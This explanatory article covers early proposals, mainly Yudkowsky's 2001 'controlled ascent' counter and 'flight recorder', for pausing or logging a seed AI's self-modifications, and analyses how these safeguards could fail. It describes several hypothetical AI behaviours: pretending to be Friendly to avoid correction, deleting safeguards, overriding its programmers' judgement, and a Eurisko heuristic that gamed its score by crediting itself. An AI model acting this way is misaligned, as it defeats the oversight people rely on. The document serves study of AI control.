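# Proposals to put human review or a slowdown between a seed AI and its own self-modifications

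## What a seed AI was, and what it means to gate its changes

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that understands its own source code and rewrites it, becoming more intelligent with each round of rewriting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), says he coined the term, and he hoped to build one. From 2001 on, he and some others with similar plans proposed that such a program record its changes, stop after a certain number of them, or wait for a person to respond, so that programmers could keep up with it. None of these projects produced a seed AI. AI systems now do part of the research that leads to later AI systems, so scientists and companies are again asking at what points a person should have to agree before the work continues.

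### Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and hard takeoff

Yudkowsky (1999) gave the fullest early definition of a seed AI in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of 24 November. He wrote that a seed AI understands its source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects atom by atom.

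That definition depends mostly on the word "understands". When a correspondent asked how a program could be made to understand anything, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, referred him to a scheme of four steps. The glossary of Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design document, explains them. A program must first represent a thing, using data structures that can hold it. Next it must notice, which means telling a coherent representation from a string of random numbers. Then it must understand what the thing is for and why it has the features it has. Finally it can invent, for example by starting with the goal of fast transport and designing a bicycle. An ordinary compiler that optimizes code gets about as far as noticing. It can find a redundant instruction, but it doesn't understand what the program is meant to do. A seed AI would know what each part of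 itself did and could design a better part.

A later definition on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, adds that the program rewrites itself "without human intervention". By that definition, a program that needs a programmer's approval for its changes is not a seed AI. Yudkowsky's 1999 and 2001 definitions cover only what the program can do, not whether anyone must approve its changes first.

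Plenty of ordinary software modifies itself in small ways, such as tuning its own settings, but in recursive self-improvement each gain must make the system better at finding the next. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, called this "strong" self-improvement and distinguished it from a "weak" sort, in which something outside does the improving and never gets more powerful itself. Human culture is his example of the weak sort, because accumulated knowledge makes further knowledge easier to gain while the brains that do the learning stay the same. He therefore cautioned that the roughly exponential growth of culture and human evolution is no guide to a strongly self-improving mind, which might start more slowly than an exponential and later outrun one.

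Yudkowsky was replying to Ben Goertzel, another designer of general AI, who had imagined a series of brains. One learns new ways of learning while its low-level rules stay fixed, another can alter the chemistry of its neurons, and another can replace the neurons with something else. He counted the first as ordinary learning and the others as strong self-improvement. A rule that covers only source code would not restrict what a program learns, which makes the program's changes harder to control in practice.

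Recursive self-improvement might lead to a hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky defined in 2001 as a rise from human level or below to far above it within days or hours, though elsewhere in the same document he wrote "weeks or hours". A slow takeoff would need months or years. He thought a hard takeoff was both the most likely outcome and the prudent one to plan for. He reasoned that a takeoff becomes possible once a program has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code, and neither depends on how much work its makers have put into its goals. The longer AI takes to arrive, the more computing power will be available, so the program may be less intelligent when the takeoff starts and will then improve faster. A project could therefore reach a takeoff before finishing its Friendly AI, his term for an AI that reliably benefits people and continues to do so as it improves itself.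 This was why he wanted safeguards, and he advised designers not to assume that people would have any input while the changes were running.

These arguments had no measurements or formal model behind them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later paper on the same dynamics, quotes Anders Sandberg's 2010 survey of existing models of technological speed-up, which found a "notable lack" of any that showed how an intelligence explosion could occur. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) also analysed limits on computation that would restrict the process. But the case for gating a seed AI requires only that nobody could rule out a hard takeoff in advance, even if one was unlikely.

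### Eurisko, and why a seed AI was supposed to be readable

These discussions drew on one real program, Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976 and developed at Stanford. His earlier program, AM, had searched for mathematical concepts but eventually stopped finding new ones. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb. He designed Eurisko to discover its own heuristics.

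Almost everything in Eurisko was a heuristic, and some heuristics could modify other heuristics, including themselves. One of them changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Yudkowsky's description, based on Lenat's papers, each heuristic was written in LISP, a language in which programs and data share one format, and Eurisko made new heuristics by splicing, altering and combining old ones. Many of the new heuristics crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running.

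Lenat applied Eurisko to a space war game and to chip design. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons ran it in a loop to generate configurations for three-dimensional microelectronic devices, and *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* reports some new designs and design rules from three experiments. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called Eurisko's results significant and unprecedented, but controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and noted that later AI projects had hardly reused its design. He regarded Eurisko as, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence. To illustrate his safeguards, he imagined a primitive self-improving AI similar to Eurisko.

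A person could read much of what Eurisko contained. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own* compares each of its concepts to a box with labelled slots. In the box for Energy Gun, a slot named "Is A" held the entries Defensive Weapon Type, Offensive Weapon Type and Physical Game Object, and another slot pointed to a separate box with the gun's range. If the program changed one of those entries overnight, a programmer who compared the two versions in the morning would see which slot had changed and could judge whether the change made sense.

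A more general reason to expect a readable machine was that a seed AI has to reason about its own goals and methods. Yudkowsky describes thermostat code that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. It keeps the room at 73, but the number 73 need not appear anywhere in the code. A second program looks up a target temperature, finds 73, and works towards it. Programmers call the first kind of knowledge procedural and the second declarative, and a program can reason about and change only its declarative knowledge. A seed AI would therefore have to hold many of its goals and methods declaratively, and its programmers could in principle look up whatever it can. In Yudkowsky's simple diagram of a choice, the program picks option A because its desirability is 23.75 and the alternative's is 8.94. An observer can trace those numbers back to the goals that produced them.

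In the same document, Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this expectation. He repeats a warning by Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, about programs whose symbols have English names. A programmer reads in such a program that a human can eat a hamburger, but the program contains only the claim that a G0122 can H8911 a G8733, and the programmer supplies the rest of the meaning. A reviewer who trusts the labels may approve a change that does something quite different from what they suggest.

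Yudkowsky also did not want a seed AI to be built entirely like Eurisko. He called Eurisko's components "crystalline", meaning that single symbols carried so much that one error could break the system, though he had looked for its source code and never seen it. He wanted a seed AI to be made of richer, more error-tolerant material, closer to a biological neural network, with the meaning spread over many parts. That would make it sturdier and presumably harder to read. This fits his table of prudent assumptions, where he tells designers to expect opaque cognition and an AI that would probably succeed in hiding bad intentions if it tried. He thought designers could hope to read a young system but advised them not to rely on being able to read a mature one.

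### The parts of a gate

A gate is a point where self-modification must stop unless a stated condition holds, such as a person's approval. For example, the makers of a program like Eurisko might want a gate if they leave it running overnight.

A gate on a seed AI's changes to itself needs a trigger, an event that activates it. The trigger could be every change, the thousandth change since the last check, a jump in the rate of change, or a high score on some test. Constant interruptions wear people out, but a trigger that fires rarely may fire too late.

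Proposals also have to specify the unit of change to be reviewed. For Eurisko the natural unit is a heuristic, since each one is a separate piece of text that can be compared before and after a change. Reviewers could instead take a night's changes as a batch, or compare whole versions of the program. Larger units mean fewer decisions, but a batch of harmless-looking edits can have a combined effect that no single edit shows. A modern neural network has no obvious small unit, because one step of training slightly changes a vast number of unlabeled numerical weights.

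In the early proposals, the reviewer was nearly always the programming team, which knew the system best but also had the most reason to want it to keep improving. An outside inspector would have less stake in that improvement but would also know less about the system. Another program could read the changes faster than either, but somebody would then have to trust a second system.

Designers can easily forget to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval, perhaps because the programmers are asleep or on holiday. If the system may go ahead without an answer, the gate gives no protection while nobody is watching. Requiring it to wait is safer, but work then halts whenever a reviewer is ill, so the team will be tempted to loosen the rule.

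The last part is enforcement, where a seed AI differs from other dangerous machinery. A company rule binds the staff, and a few lines of code can bind a program that never changes those lines. But a seed AI can by definition rewrite its own source code, including any gate written there. The alternatives are to put the gate somewhere the program cannot reach, such as separate hardware, or to give the program goals that lead it to keep the gate.

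### Logging, pausing and asking first

The lightest arrangement is to log each change. The overnight program writes the old and new text of every altered heuristic to a disk it cannot erase, and the programmers read the disk in the morning. Logging is not strictly a gate, because changes take effect without waiting for anyone, but it belongs with the gates because reviewers in the other arrangements need a record to review. A log helps people find and undo a bad change, provided the change has not already put the system beyond their control.

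A pause after a threshold lets changes through up to some limit and then stops them. A clear example is Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" of 2001, in which a counter of improvements would halt self-improvement until the programmers responded. People need to check only occasionally, and if they don't respond, self-improvement stops at the limit. But changes below the limit take effect without review, so the protection depends on how well people guess how much change is safe.

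Under prior approval, no change takes effect until a person accepts it. A new heuristic would wait in a queue until a named programmer let it in, much as many software teams hold a colleague's code until someone else has looked at it. In 2024, a group of scientists asked for explicit human approval of AI self-improvement. Prior approval is the strictest and slowest arrangement, since the program can improve no faster than its reviewers work. But a tired reviewer can accept a hundred changes in an afternoon, so approval does not guarantee comprehension, which is a responsible person's ability to explain what a change does and why it was made.

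### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

The proposals above picture one program that edits itself while it runs. Some people still describe the aim that way. The venture investor GV, in *Recursive Superintelligence*, writes of a company whose systems are to rewrite their own codebase, though an investor's account of its own investment is weak evidence of what exists. The more usual modern counterpart is an AI company where AI systems write the code and run the experiments behind the next model. This work produces a new model and leaves the one doing the work unchanged. That is closer to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. Training and releasing a new model take time and money and involve people, so a gate has natural places to stop the process. But reviewers must then assess an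 entire new model, together with the many thousands of lines of code and the experiments that went into it, and they cannot compare its weights with the old ones slot by slot.

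## 2001: a counter that stops self-improvement until programmers respond

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a pause that would begin once self-improvement passed a threshold. The proposal appears in a part of *Creating Friendly AI* about what a project should do if a hard takeoff starts before the project is ready. He called the pause a "controlled ascent" and described it as "Slow down and ask for directions." In a primitive program, a few lines of ordinary code would count self-improvements and stop them when too many had occurred without a response from the programmers. A more advanced AI would stop because pausing had become one of its own goals. In both cases, the programmers would use the pause to bring the AI's goals into line with its new abilities, and growth would then resume.

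### Why a project might need to pause

The proposal addresses the risk that a program could become capable of a hard takeoff before its makers have finished work on its goals. Inefficient design increases this risk. If the first version of an AI wastes most of its computing power, its makers need a great deal of hardware to get it working at all. Once the AI learns to write efficient code, the same hardware can support a far higher intelligence.

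Yudkowsky thought an AI's makers had to finish work on its goals before it outgrew human intelligence. He counted an unFriendly AI above that level as a total loss for humanity, even if its makers kept it in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. So he recommended that programmers ask even a Friendly AI to hold off on improving itself while they caught up. "I would be dreadfully, dreadfully nervous during a controlled ascent," he wrote.

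Yudkowsky wanted some version of the safeguard even in very weak systems, such as Eurisko. When Lenat first switched it on, nobody had shown that a program of that kind couldn't take off, so in Yudkowsky's view Lenat ran a real but tiny risk. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had similarly asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and three of them later wrote a paper with calculations to show that it couldn't happen. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody ever considered the risk from Eurisko, and nothing in its design could have guided a takeoff if one had begun. He admitted that the danger looked absurd in hindsight. The comparison is not an estimate of how likely a takeoff is, but it is a reasonable argument for a precaution that takes almost no effort.

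Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in October 2000, when he wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that would grow slowly and work within the human economy. He hoped to change Goertzel's mind, or at least get him to agree that it made sense to overdesign for the possibility that an AI would grow quickly.

A very well-prepared project could do without the pause, because nothing its programmers could still do would make the AI noticeably safer, and no test they could run would be likely to reveal a catastrophic mistake. A commercial project that had done only the minimum would have a lot of work left and might need a long pause.

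Yudkowsky expected the time available to depend mostly on the public mood, because news of a takeoff might cause a worldwide panic. He therefore wanted a project facing a takeoff to tell only the "Friendship Evangelist", an adviser the Singularity Institute hoped to employ, who would tell no one else, including Yudkowsky. A handful of people would then decide when it was safe for the AI to resume improving itself.

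### How the counter works

Yudkowsky called the Eurisko-like program in his example RSIS, for "recursively self-improving system". Each time RSIS creates a heuristic, improves one, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery, the improvements counter goes up by one. On an average day, the counter goes up by 1,000.

In the simplest version, a second piece of code watches for 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. If that happens, it pages the programmers, saves the state of the system and shuts it down. The code checks the total every time an improvement registers, because checking once an hour would save only a trivial amount of computation, and a program on fast hardware could change a great deal in an hour.

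Yudkowsky then described a more general version that counts improvements since the programmers last responded. A programmer responds by pressing a switch or typing a command that validates the improvements made up to, say, half an hour ago. Validated improvements no longer count towards the limit. If the team validates at the end of each working day, RSIS should never get near 50,000 in normal use.

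He also softened what happens at the limit, because he thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme and came close to treating the AI as an enemy. At 50,000 unvalidated improvements, RSIS keeps running but stops trying to improve itself. Some learning may continue automatically, so he allowed another 1,000 changes before a full shutdown. The times in this table are calculated from his figures, assuming that nobody validates any improvements and the rate never falls.

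| Unvalidated improvements | What happens | Time to reach it at 1,000 a day | Time to reach it at 10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert | 10 days | 1 hour |
| 50,000 | The system stops trying to improve itself | 50 days | 5 hours |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down | 51 days | 5 hours 6 minutes |
| 51,050 | Fixed code forces a shutdown, in an AI that handles the earlier steps through its own goals | 51 days 1 hour | 5 hours 6 minutes 18 seconds |

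Suppose the programmers bring the count to zero at six in the evening and go home, and RSIS then speeds up to 10,000 improvements an hour. They get an alert at seven, and self-improvement stops at eleven. If the stop fails and the changes continue at the same rate, the system shuts down six minutes later. When the programmers come back at eight in the morning, the program has made at most about 51,000 new changes, instead of the 140,000 it would have made without the counter.

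During a two-week holiday at the normal rate, RSIS makes 14,000 improvements. That sets off the alert on the tenth day but falls well short of the 50,000 needed to stop self-improvement. To reach that limit, RSIS would have to average about 3,570 improvements a day, roughly three and a half times its usual pace. Yudkowsky considered this convenient because the team could go away without worrying too much about how far the system might change. But it also means that two weeks of unsupervised self-modification count as normal operation.

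Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the limit of 50,000, which equals fifty ordinary days of improvement. A real project would have to choose its own number by watching how its program behaved. A low limit would interrupt the team constantly, especially if growth came in bursts. He had predicted in 1998 that a seed AI would grow in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either makes enough further gains possible to keep the process going or doesn't. Each snap could set off the counter and then stop.

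This didn't bother him. He expected almost none of the alarms to signal a real takeoff, but he thought programmers should be present for any sudden jump rather than arrive in the morning to find their program unrecognizable. They could also use the no-improvement state to keep the program from modifying itself while they made a set of coordinated changes.

### What a validation records

A programmer who validates the system vouches for its general state. Yudkowsky gave the meaning of a validation as "We've been watching and you still looked OK as of half an hour ago." The programmer can give one without looking at any of the altered heuristics, so it doesn't show that anyone has understood the changes.

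In his example, programmers watch with interest while RSIS makes 10,000 improvements an hour, see no reason to slow it down, and validate repeatedly so that it can keep running at full speed. Each validation covers changes up to half an hour ago, so 5,000 remain on the counter. The programmers then have four and a half hours before the next validation is due. At that rate, a single press of the switch can clear 45,000 changes, more than anyone could read in the time.

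Validation ensures that somebody is present who could notice a crash, an odd result or a sudden acceleration. It works like the pedal that drivers of some trains must keep pressing to stop the brakes from coming on. The pedal shows that the driver is awake but gives no information about the track ahead. If nobody validates the changes, growth stops after at most 50,000 of them.

Replacing the daily limit with a limit on unvalidated changes also affects which kinds of growth the counter can stop. A program that made 40,000 improvements a day would never reach 50,000 in 24 hours, so under the first version it could run for years with nobody watching. Under the second, it would stop after 30 hours without a validation. But a program that made 10,000 an hour while an attentive team kept validating them would trip the first version after five hours and could run indefinitely under the second.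 The later design therefore protects well against absent programmers, but not against programmers who are present and too excited, hurried or confused to stop.

### Making the pause one of the AI's goals

Fixed code can hold back an AI only while the AI is too simple to notice it. A more capable AI might see that it had lost eight hours, or that something had switched off its self-improvement, and treat this as a fault to repair. Yudkowsky believed that a safeguard needs the AI's agreement once the AI passes a certain level of ability, so he proposed giving it a reason to stop.

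In his design, an AI values Friendliness and treats self-improvement only as a subgoal, desirable because the AI predicts that a more intelligent version of itself will be better at Friendliness. The programmers would add the prediction that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may lead away from Friendliness. The AI would then track how much it has grown and how much guidance it has received. The count of unvalidated improvements is a quick measure of the gap between the two.

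While the gap is below 50,000, further growth is highly desirable, with an illustrative value of +1,000. Above 50,000 the value changes to −100, so the AI stops anything it was doing purely in order to grow and calls the programmers. If growth still continues past 51,000, the value falls to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis until the programmers arrive. It might also prepare a short report of how many improvements it made and how fast. The AI keeps the improvements it already has, because only additional growth has become undesirable. If past growth had become undesirable too, the AI might try to undo its whole development.

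The two negative values would affect borderline cases differently. Suppose an experiment is worth +300 (another invented number) to a task the programmers have set, and would also make the AI slightly more capable. When the counter is just above 50,000, the total is +200 and the experiment can go ahead. Above 51,000, the total is −9,700 and it can't. The AI therefore stays useful for a while after it stops seeking growth, and programmers can talk to it while they work out what happened. Yudkowsky thought this much safer than a shutdown, after which people would have to do a lot of repair work without the AI's help before they could safely wake it.

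He recommended combining goals with fixed code for AIs that could hold such a subgoal but couldn't yet read all their own code. The AI's own goals would have it stop improving itself when the counter reached 50,000 and shut down at 51,000. If both of these safeguards failed, fixed code would force a shutdown at 51,050. Programmers could leave this code undocumented, so long as a later, wiser version of the AI that found it would agree that the earlier version had needed it.

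A subgoal can also cover changes that a simple counter misses. An AI that knows why it should stay in step with its programmers might notice improvements accumulating in an obscure part of its code and tell them. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to know that guidance might include changes to its source code as well as new information about its goals.

He planned to make the pause an "ethical injunction", a rule that the AI never breaks even when breaking it seems fully justified. The rationale is that an AI that concludes it can safely skip the pause is more likely to have made a mistake than to be right, so over many such occasions it does better by always waiting.

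This assumes that the AI still has roughly the right goals when it reaches the limit. If an early change damaged its concern for Friendliness, the same change could remove its reason to count honestly or to contact the programmers. In that case, the backstop at 51,050 would help only if the AI had not yet found it and the counter still worked.

### Where the counter and the request fail

Yudkowsky called the coded version a makeshift safeguard and acknowledged its weaknesses. The counter adds one for every improvement, whether that is a slightly better setting or a new method of inventing heuristics. It would not detect a takeoff that consisted of a few very good changes, or one in which the program reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He guessed that the simple counter provided 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, but he had no way to measure either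 figure.

A program that can edit its own code might delete the counter even without a harmful goal. If nothing in its goals explains the counter, code that suddenly turns off self-improvement looks like a bug. He proposed setting the limit low enough that self-improvement would stop before the program could rewrite everything. The programmers would arrive the next morning and add an explanation of the pause before restarting the program. He thought a limit of fifty normal days' improvement would probably work. But a program could learn to rewrite all its code within that limit, and the counter might then be gone before it triggered.

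Giving the AI a reason to pause solves that problem, but the reason has to remain true. A delay makes sense to a Friendly AI if its programmers use the time to make a good outcome more likely. Yudkowsky thought it was probably impossible to justify to any sensible goal system a permanent delay, or a series of temporary ones that the AI came to see as loss of nerve. When the programmers asked for time, the AI would ultimately judge whether they were using it well.

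The request also loses its force once the AI understands its programmers well enough to know what they will say. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary, after Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In his design, anything the programmers say about the AI's goals is evidence about what those goals should be. Suppose an AI is 90% confident that its recent changes have left its goals sound. Suppose also that its programmers always validate sound goals and catch unsound ones four times out of five. These numbers are invented, but with them a validation raises the AI's confidence to

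$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.20} \approx 0.98,$$

and an objection would prove that something was wrong. The answer is worth waiting for.

An AI beyond the boundary can work out the programmers' answer in advance and adjust its beliefs accordingly, so hearing the answer makes almost no difference. If the AI gives a validation $V$ a probability close to 1, then $P(S \mid V) \approx P(S)$, where $S$ is the claim that its goals are sound. Yudkowsky thought the AI would still heed its programmers. If they would have told it to stop for good reasons, it would stop without being told.

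This covers what the AI learns from a pause but not what the programmers learn. They can't see whether the AI predicts them correctly, and an obvious way for them to find out would be for the AI to ask them. Yudkowsky accepted that a young AI might wrongly believe it had crossed the boundary. He thought the opposite mistake was equally likely, because the AI would lack the human tendency to overrate oneself. He also thought an injunction to "wait and be sure" would leave enough margin, and he wanted the AI to believe that its model of the programmers was too uncertain to replace them during a controlled ascent. He had no AI to test any of this on. Both protections are beliefs held by the AI, so people would have to rely on its judgement of when it no longer needed to ask them.

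### Whether an AI that understands the pause still needs it

Yudkowsky ended his discussion with a doubt about the whole scheme. He wrote that an AI "really" understands why it should slow down only if it could have reached that conclusion without its programmers' help. But an AI with a goal system that well developed could probably handle a takeoff at any speed. The pause might then be useless, because an AI that needed it wouldn't understand why it should slow down.

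Yudkowsky answered that an AI can accept a reason without being able to discover it. A new pharmacist can follow a rule to phone the doctor about any dose above a certain limit, and understand why the rule exists, years before being able to set the limit. An AI could agree to slow down if it believed its current goals might be mistaken, treated its programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones, and knew that it made errors. Yudkowsky thought these beliefs, together with the injunction, were enough to justify a request to wait, though they would not be enough to guide the AI through a takeoff.

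There is probably a stage at which asking the AI to pause is both effective and necessary, but it may not last long. If the AI takes a year to pass through it, the programmers have plenty of time to explain the pause and use it. At 10,000 improvements an hour, the AI might pass through in an afternoon. The coded counter could give the programmers some time, but it is most dependable in simple programs, which are the least likely to take off.

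The claim that understanding makes the pause unnecessary is also doubtful. Surgeons know why their teams count the instruments after an operation, and the teams still count them. An AI could understand every reason for outside review and still have a flaw that only an outsider would see. Yudkowsky himself allowed that an AI at this level might choose to slow down, test its goals and question its programmers as an added margin of safety. The pause could therefore remain useful in a very advanced AI, but people would no longer control it.

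### The SIAI Guidelines and the mailing lists

The Singularity Institute also issued a shorter document, the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, with numbered recommendations for designers. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) responded with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he posted to SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed superhuman intelligence. He complained that several of the recommendations relied on undefined words, such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", which the programmers or the AI would have to define. He expected wealthy companies and governments to build the most powerful AIs and choose definitions that suited them, so he wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations. Hibbard didn't discuss the counter, but his complaint also applies to validation, because a programmer has to confirm that the AI "still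 looked OK" without a definition of "OK".

Yudkowsky replied the next day. He agreed that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and said he was working to fix that. But he thought no guidelines he could write, however precise, would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them from scratch. He also rejected the idea that government workers could look at an AI's design and tell whether it was safe.

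His answer implies that the programmers' competence matters more than the rule they follow. In 2001 he had recommended the counter for any recursively self-improving system, partly because it was easy to program and didn't require solving any research problem. He had claimed only that a counter linked to a shutdown, together with a basic Friendly goal system, gave an AI a "nonzero chance" of handling a takeoff safely. That claim is compatible with his reply to Hibbard, but a team that installed the counter without understanding its AI would gain very little from each validation.

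Others in these circles wanted to slow the process from outside. In June 2002, Eugen Leitl argued on the Extropians mailing list that people could considerably influence when a takeoff began and how violently it developed at first, and that a gentler start would give slower systems, including humans, time to adapt. Yudkowsky called the gentler start "wishful thinking" and asked what would cause it. He wrote that smart minds build smarter minds, so the process naturally tends towards a hard takeoff. He also denied that Friendly AI depended on constraining an AI's growth.

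Yudkowsky was even more firmly against slowing the whole field. In the spring of 2001, he told another correspondent that he had explained in detail why slowing down increased the risk. One such reason, in his message to Leitl, was that a slowdown would affect nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial before military, and liberal democracies before rogue states.

A controlled ascent is much narrower, since it delays one AI whose makers have decided they need time. But his objection still partly applies, because less careful rivals would keep working during the pause. When he considered how long a controlled ascent could last, he discussed public panic but not competitors.

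The institute soon moved on to a different theory of what a Friendly AI should want, called Collective Volition. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the Guidelines the institute's previous position. He credited the new theory with removing the undefined terms, but he thought it still paid too little attention to politics before a takeoff. *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's Alignment Forum wiki summary of Yudkowsky's document, describes controlled ascent as a temporary delay while the programmers catch up.

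## 2001: recording every change, and why the AI had to consent

The improvements counter measured how much a program had changed but did not record the changes themselves. To record them, Yudkowsky proposed a flight recorder, a tamper-proof log from which programmers could rebuild the AI's exact state at any past moment. He worried that a mature AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably realize that its programmers would want to correct it, and might pretend to be Friendly until they could no longer stop it. If nobody noticed the intention to deceive when it formed, the AI would look normal from then on.

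### Rebuilding any past state

A flight recorder doesn't need to store everything that happens inside the AI. On deterministic hardware, the same starting state and the same inputs always produce the same result. If $s_t$ is the complete state of the machine at clock tick $t$, and $x_t$ is whatever arrives from outside at that tick, then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t),$$

where the hardware determines $f$. Anyone who has the initial state and the full list of inputs can rerun the process and arrive at the state for any later tick. Self-modification doesn't break this, because the AI's code is part of its state and each rewrite follows from earlier states and inputs.

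The record must include every input, including sensor data, the programmers' typing and all source code they add, each timed to the nearest clock tick. The team must also be able to reset any clock the AI can read, since a program that checks the time may behave differently on a rerun. The recorder captures incoming data before it reaches anything the AI controls, and writes it to storage that neither the AI nor the staff can alter.

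With such a record, the team can rerun the AI's entire history and check that the result matches the current AI. A match shows that no unrecorded input or code ever got in. Yudkowsky thought the greater benefit was that investigators wouldn't have to catch an intention to conceal as it happened. They could look for it a month or twenty years later, using whatever tools existed by then, so the AI would have to hide it from those future tools as well.

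The extra time helps only if people still control the AI when they find the evidence. In a hard takeoff lasting hours, evidence found the following year would be useless, so the recorder works best alongside a pause or with a system that improves slowly. Interpreting the recorded states is a separate problem, because a rebuilt state is an enormous quantity of memory contents and somebody still has to invent tools that could find a particular thought in it.

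For the complete check, Yudkowsky wanted the recorder running from the first moments of the first AI an organization built, or at least the first to pass anything on to a later one. He was especially concerned about inherited material that people can't read, such as memories and neural networks. For the search through past thoughts, recording had to begin no later than the first version that could access its own source code.

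### What the recorder would cost

A full check takes as much computing as the AI has used since its creation. For a three-year-old project, that could take another three years on the original hardware, or about 110 days on a system ten times as fast. Snapshots reduce the work for a narrower search. If the team saves the AI's complete state every week, it can reconstruct any moment from the snapshot before it by rerunning at most a week of computation.

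The tools for analysing the record may be harder to provide than the computing power. People have to develop them without help from the AI, because an AI with something to hide could build a blind spot into them. Yudkowsky expected seed AI programmers to find this "extremely onerous", presumably because help with programming is much of what a seed AI offers them. The team would also have to keep buying storage and document a large network of computers well enough to reproduce it.

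He concluded that only very large, well-funded projects could have a flight recorder, and that the Singularity Institute was unlikely to be one of them at the start. He thought a recorder would remove anxiety "out of all proportion to the amount of risk reduction", but would still reduce risk enough to be worth the effort for a project with plenty of money.

### A cheaper record that needs the AI's help

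Yudkowsky's less demanding alternative, the "poor man's flight recorder", gives up exact reconstruction. The AI and its programmers together build a subsystem that automatically writes human-readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't alter. While the AI worked on its own memory system, the subsystem might write lines such as "looking for duplicate entries" and "merging these two". If the AI began to consider hiding a change from its programmers, the subsystem would record that before the AI could act.

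He set three conditions for this to work:

- The desire to conceal must show at the level that the subsystem summarizes.
- A person with trusted tools must be able to recognize it for what it is.
- The subsystem must record it before the AI can plan and carry out the concealment.

None of these is easy to guarantee. A summary of deliberate reasoning might miss a habit buried in low-level code. A line of plain English might look innocent because of its wording, a problem McDermott warned about in programs whose symbols have English names. On fast hardware, the last condition depends on which of two parts of the same machine acts first.

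Yudkowsky also advised projects with little money to save frequent snapshots, perhaps log their inputs less precisely, and use a version-control system such as CVS, which can restore the source code from any earlier time. He considered this common sense for any complex programming project. Weekly snapshots would probably miss the moment an intention formed, but anything hidden in them would still have to escape detection in later inspections. Version control preserves the code but not what the AI has learned while running it.

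The full recorder can work from outside the AI without its cooperation, but the one that records summaries depends on the AI, which helps build the subsystem that writes them and may later be able to rewrite that subsystem. The AI therefore needs a reason to keep the record accurate.

### Why an imposed safeguard would not last

Lenat had already run into this problem on a small scale with Eurisko. Yudkowsky quotes his account of a heuristic that quickly reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including any ordinary safeguard Lenat might add, so he put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it. Yudkowsky thought this solution would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not in the long term.

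"You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI," he wrote. He argued that over many rounds of rewriting, a seed AI would restore code that serves its goals. If programmers replaced its fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI would notice and switch back. If they deleted the algorithm entirely, it would notice the gap and write another. But if the AI deleted a safeguard that served none of its goals, as it might delete an unexplained counter, it would have no reason to write another.

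The same thing happens to beliefs. Programmers could write code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show. Once the AI can examine its own beliefs, it will find and correct the error. To protect the false belief, the programmers would have to block that kind of self-examination, then protect the block. Every gain in the AI's intelligence would alarm them. Yudkowsky called this predicament the "Adversarial Swamp".

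He concluded that a subgoal is stable only if the AI could eventually have arrived at it without help. Programmers can introduce one early, supported only by their word, as long as the reason they give is true and the AI will come to understand it. If they justified a recorder with a lie, the AI would have no reason to keep the recorder once it discovered the lie.

This argument is strongest for safeguards in software that the AI can edit. A write-once disk on a separate machine keeps working whether or not the AI sees a reason for it. Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI, which would rule out hardware safeguards too. But that assumption is about very capable systems, and it doesn't follow from a program's ability to rewrite itself.

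### Unity of will

Yudkowsky relied on "unity of will" rather than force. Under unity of will, the AI and its programmers reach the same decision about a safeguard because they share a goal and agree on the facts. People find this hard to imagine because they hear moral statements from their own point of view. If John Doe says his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. Yudkowsky expected an AI without evolved self-interest to think about itself in the third person, as a system that might fail, like any other. He thought the AI and its programmers could agree about the AI's reliability, just as two people can usually agree about whether a third is reliable.

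An AI that thinks like this can accept a safeguard that restricts it. Let $p$ be the probability that its goals will fail, $L$ the loss that a record would then prevent, and $c$ the cost of the record to an AI whose goals are sound. The record is worth having if

$$pL > (1-p)c.$$

If the chance of failure is 1%, the loss from failure is 1,000 and the burden on a Friendly AI is 1, then the expected loss is 10 and the expected burden is 0.99. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a safeguard can be worthwhile if it is a small nuisance to a Friendly AI and greatly hampers an unFriendly one.

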